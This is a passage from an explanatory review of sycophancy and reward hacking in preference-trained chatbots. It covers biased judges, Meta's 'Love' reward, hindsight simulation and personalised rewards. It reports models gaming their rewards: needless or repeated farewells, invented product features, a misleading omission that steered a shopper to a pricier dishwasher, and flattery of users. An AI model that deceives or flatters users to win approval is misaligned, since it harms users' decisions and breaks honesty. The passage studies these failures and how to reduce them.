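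Keeping these tests out of training prevents the model from learning their weaknesses directly, but the provider can still exploit those weaknesses by accident. If a test misses a flattering model 10% of the time, and the provider submits ten such models whose results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A release test also works only if the provider obeys it. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts because users seemed to like it.

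### Outside judges can flatter too

All of these methods rely on outside judges to give flattery low scores. If the judges had given the flattering code review 0.8 instead of 0.4, it would meet a minimum score of 0.7, and the candid review would have the higher weighted sum only if $w$ were below 0.2.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human judges favour agreement, using an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons by crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected answer 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, which collected judgements from five countries to study differences in values, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that were true.

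The datasets differed more when users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points, while in Community Alignment it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. The prompts and models also differed, so the choice of judges may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a reason to recruit outside judges with no stake in the conversation.

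AI judges can acquire the same bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had Claude write a rubric for each. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although the request hadn't mentioned agreement. They then trained some copies of a small Llama model with these rubrics and others with rubrics for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The effect is modest, and rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. A provider should still check that criteria such as supportiveness don't lead its outside judge to reward answers for winning users' approval.

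### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a test of a weighted combination in a live product, Meta's chatbot Meta AI. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, or "Love" reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note. Meta's researchers preferred this signal to thumbs-up ratings partly because it was more closely related to whether people kept using the product. A heart ratio 10 percentage points higher on a new user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

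The reward model that predicts these reactions, P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that reads the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. The researchers trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Answers without a heart counted as negative, although most users never react. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the penalties on refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract them.

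P[Love] predicted live results well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in A/B tests. The researchers therefore suggest using it as a release gate, alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. But nobody had trained those versions to raise P[Love], and a measure can become less reliable once a model learns to exploit it.

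They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, with a divergence penalty. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on Love varied. Each reward had its own set of prompts, with adversarial ones for safety and ordinary users' messages for Love. The weights therefore balanced three separate tasks rather than three scores for the same answer, and an answer could be chosen for its Love score without the safety model having scored it.

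| Version | Weight on Love | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Love reactions, live | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1.53 | 11.4% | | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1.46 | 12.8% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1.28 | 12.7% | +28% | 2.8% |

The live test assigned users to versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The aggressive version's 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many, so the true intervals are probably wider. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length.

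The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences in score are meaningful when a reward is trained on comparisons. For two answers whose scores differ by 0.25, the helpfulness model gives about a 56% chance that annotators will choose the higher-scoring one, so the aggressive version lost a noticeable but moderate amount of helpfulness.

The most visible form of reward hacking was saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it replied with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers limited the problem by lowering the weight on Love. They suggest adding a constraint so that the model optimizes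 for Love only when its helpfulness score is high. They expect a helpfulness model to accept a farewell only when the user is leaving, but they didn't test this.

### Asking again after the consequences

A user who sends a heart at the end of a conversation often can't know yet whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated consequence of the advice before asking what they thought of it.

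Their argument is that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the model can influence her expectations. Let $s$ be the facts that decide how her choice turns out, $U(s)$ the value of that outcome to her, and $z$ her state of mind after the conversation. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating track

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

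Here $b$ is what she believes about the facts and $P$ is what the simulator predicts. A false claim can change $b$ and raise the first value without improving anything. If the simulator doesn't base its predictions on the model's claims, a false claim can't change $P$, so the model can raise the second value only by helping her choose better.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had served her better. This produced 10,000 training comparisons for each advisory task. The researchers defined true utility as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product didn't meet her requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price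 she paid. If the cheapest 8K television cost \$1,438, a shopper who paid \$1,860 for another one would have a utility of 0.77.

When trained on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B learned to claim features that products didn't have. After PPO training, its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. Training with hindsight about the purchased product lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

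Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who were given a requirement and consulted one of the chatbots through prepared answers:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
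| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would not have favored the honest chatbot. The participants weren't spending their own money, and each session took about five minutes, but the outcomes they learned were clear and correct.

Delayed judgement changes the scores being combined. If the developer in the code-review example later discovered the bugs that the flattering review had left out, her score for it might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The candid review would then have the higher combined score, however the two sources of feedback were weighted.

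How well this works depends on the simulator. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, utility after PPO training was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above −0.71. Liang and colleagues explain that a simulator's mistakes don't reward deception if they are independent of what the chatbot tells the user. They can still lead to bad advice. For example, a simulator that wrongly predicted that cheap televisions would break would train the chatbot to recommend expensive ones. Checking a television against a list of features is far easier than predicting whether a patch will cause trouble next month. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough to predict long chains of consequences.

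The simulated shoppers were checked against people in only ten scenarios, with 30 participants each. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, but a model that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would also do so in about one test out of nine.

Partial hindsight allows another kind of deception. In one case, the model trained with it told a shopper that only a \$950 dishwasher had the adjustable racks she needed, although a \$770 one had them too. After buying the more expensive one, she learned that it had the racks but not that she could have paid less. Revealing the facts about every option would prevent this, but in most real decisions nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

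### What should adapt to one user

The methods so far use the same reward for everyone, so on matters of taste, such as how long an explanation should be, they favour the majority. *LoRe* (2025) gives each user $i$ her own weights over a shared set of $B$ rewards:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{i,k}\,R_k(x,y)$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose one shared reward measures brevity and another measures detail, and a short explanation scores 1 for brevity and 0.2 for detail. A developer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives it a reward of 0.92, and one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives it 0.28. Because the shared rewards stay fixed, the provider only has to learn a few weights for a new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) fits a new user's weights in a similar model using a few dozen ranked pairs.

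The same flexibility is dangerous if one of the shared rewards measures agreement. A user who often rewards flattery would get a high weight on that reward, and the model would flatter her even if the average weight across all users was below 5/9. One remedy is to personalise only the users' part of the objective and keep the outside minimum, $e(x,y) \ge c$, the same for everyone. Methods for personal rewards may lack such a limit. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) acknowledges that its method doesn't enforce safety constraints, and suggests adding a shared safety model to filter or restrict the answers.

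Deciding what belongs in the shared part is harder. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) infers it from what all users reject. This could identify deleting people's files as unacceptable, but not flattery, which many people like, or encouraging a harmful habit, which a few people reward. Accuracy and honest reporting therefore need a standard that doesn't depend on users' preferences. Some protections can still vary between users. *SafeCRS* (2026) argues that a limit for the whole population misses personal sensitivities, for example to horror films in recommendations. A user could reasonably make the shared limits stricter for herself, but not weaker.

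Recent studies disagree about how much personalisation weakens accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message designed to invite that user's agreement. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. When about 32,000 tokens of scientific and technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase fell to 2.42 points.

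By contrast, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalisation made models more emotionally validating but mostly didn't make them agree more with wrong answers. Eight of nine models showed no significant change on philosophy questions from an exam-style test, and seven of nine showed none on law questions. The tasks may explain the difference. An exam question has a fixed answer that rarely depends on the user's profile, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their messages to fit each profile and included moral claims and users' beliefs about themselves. Both studies put information about the user in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so neither measures what training on one person's rewards would do.

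Training can make a model use personal details where they don't belong. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on user profiles drew on a user's interest in Barbie to answer a question about hazardous incidents. A personal reward may also add little if the model already has the user's profile. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a small ranking model that used no preference labels from the target user matched the best of the personal reward models that divide preferences into shared parts. Every candidate answer had been written using the user's profile, so most of the adaptation happened before ranking.

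Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. A coding agent could follow a developer's style notes while writing a patch, then report the test results without using those notes.
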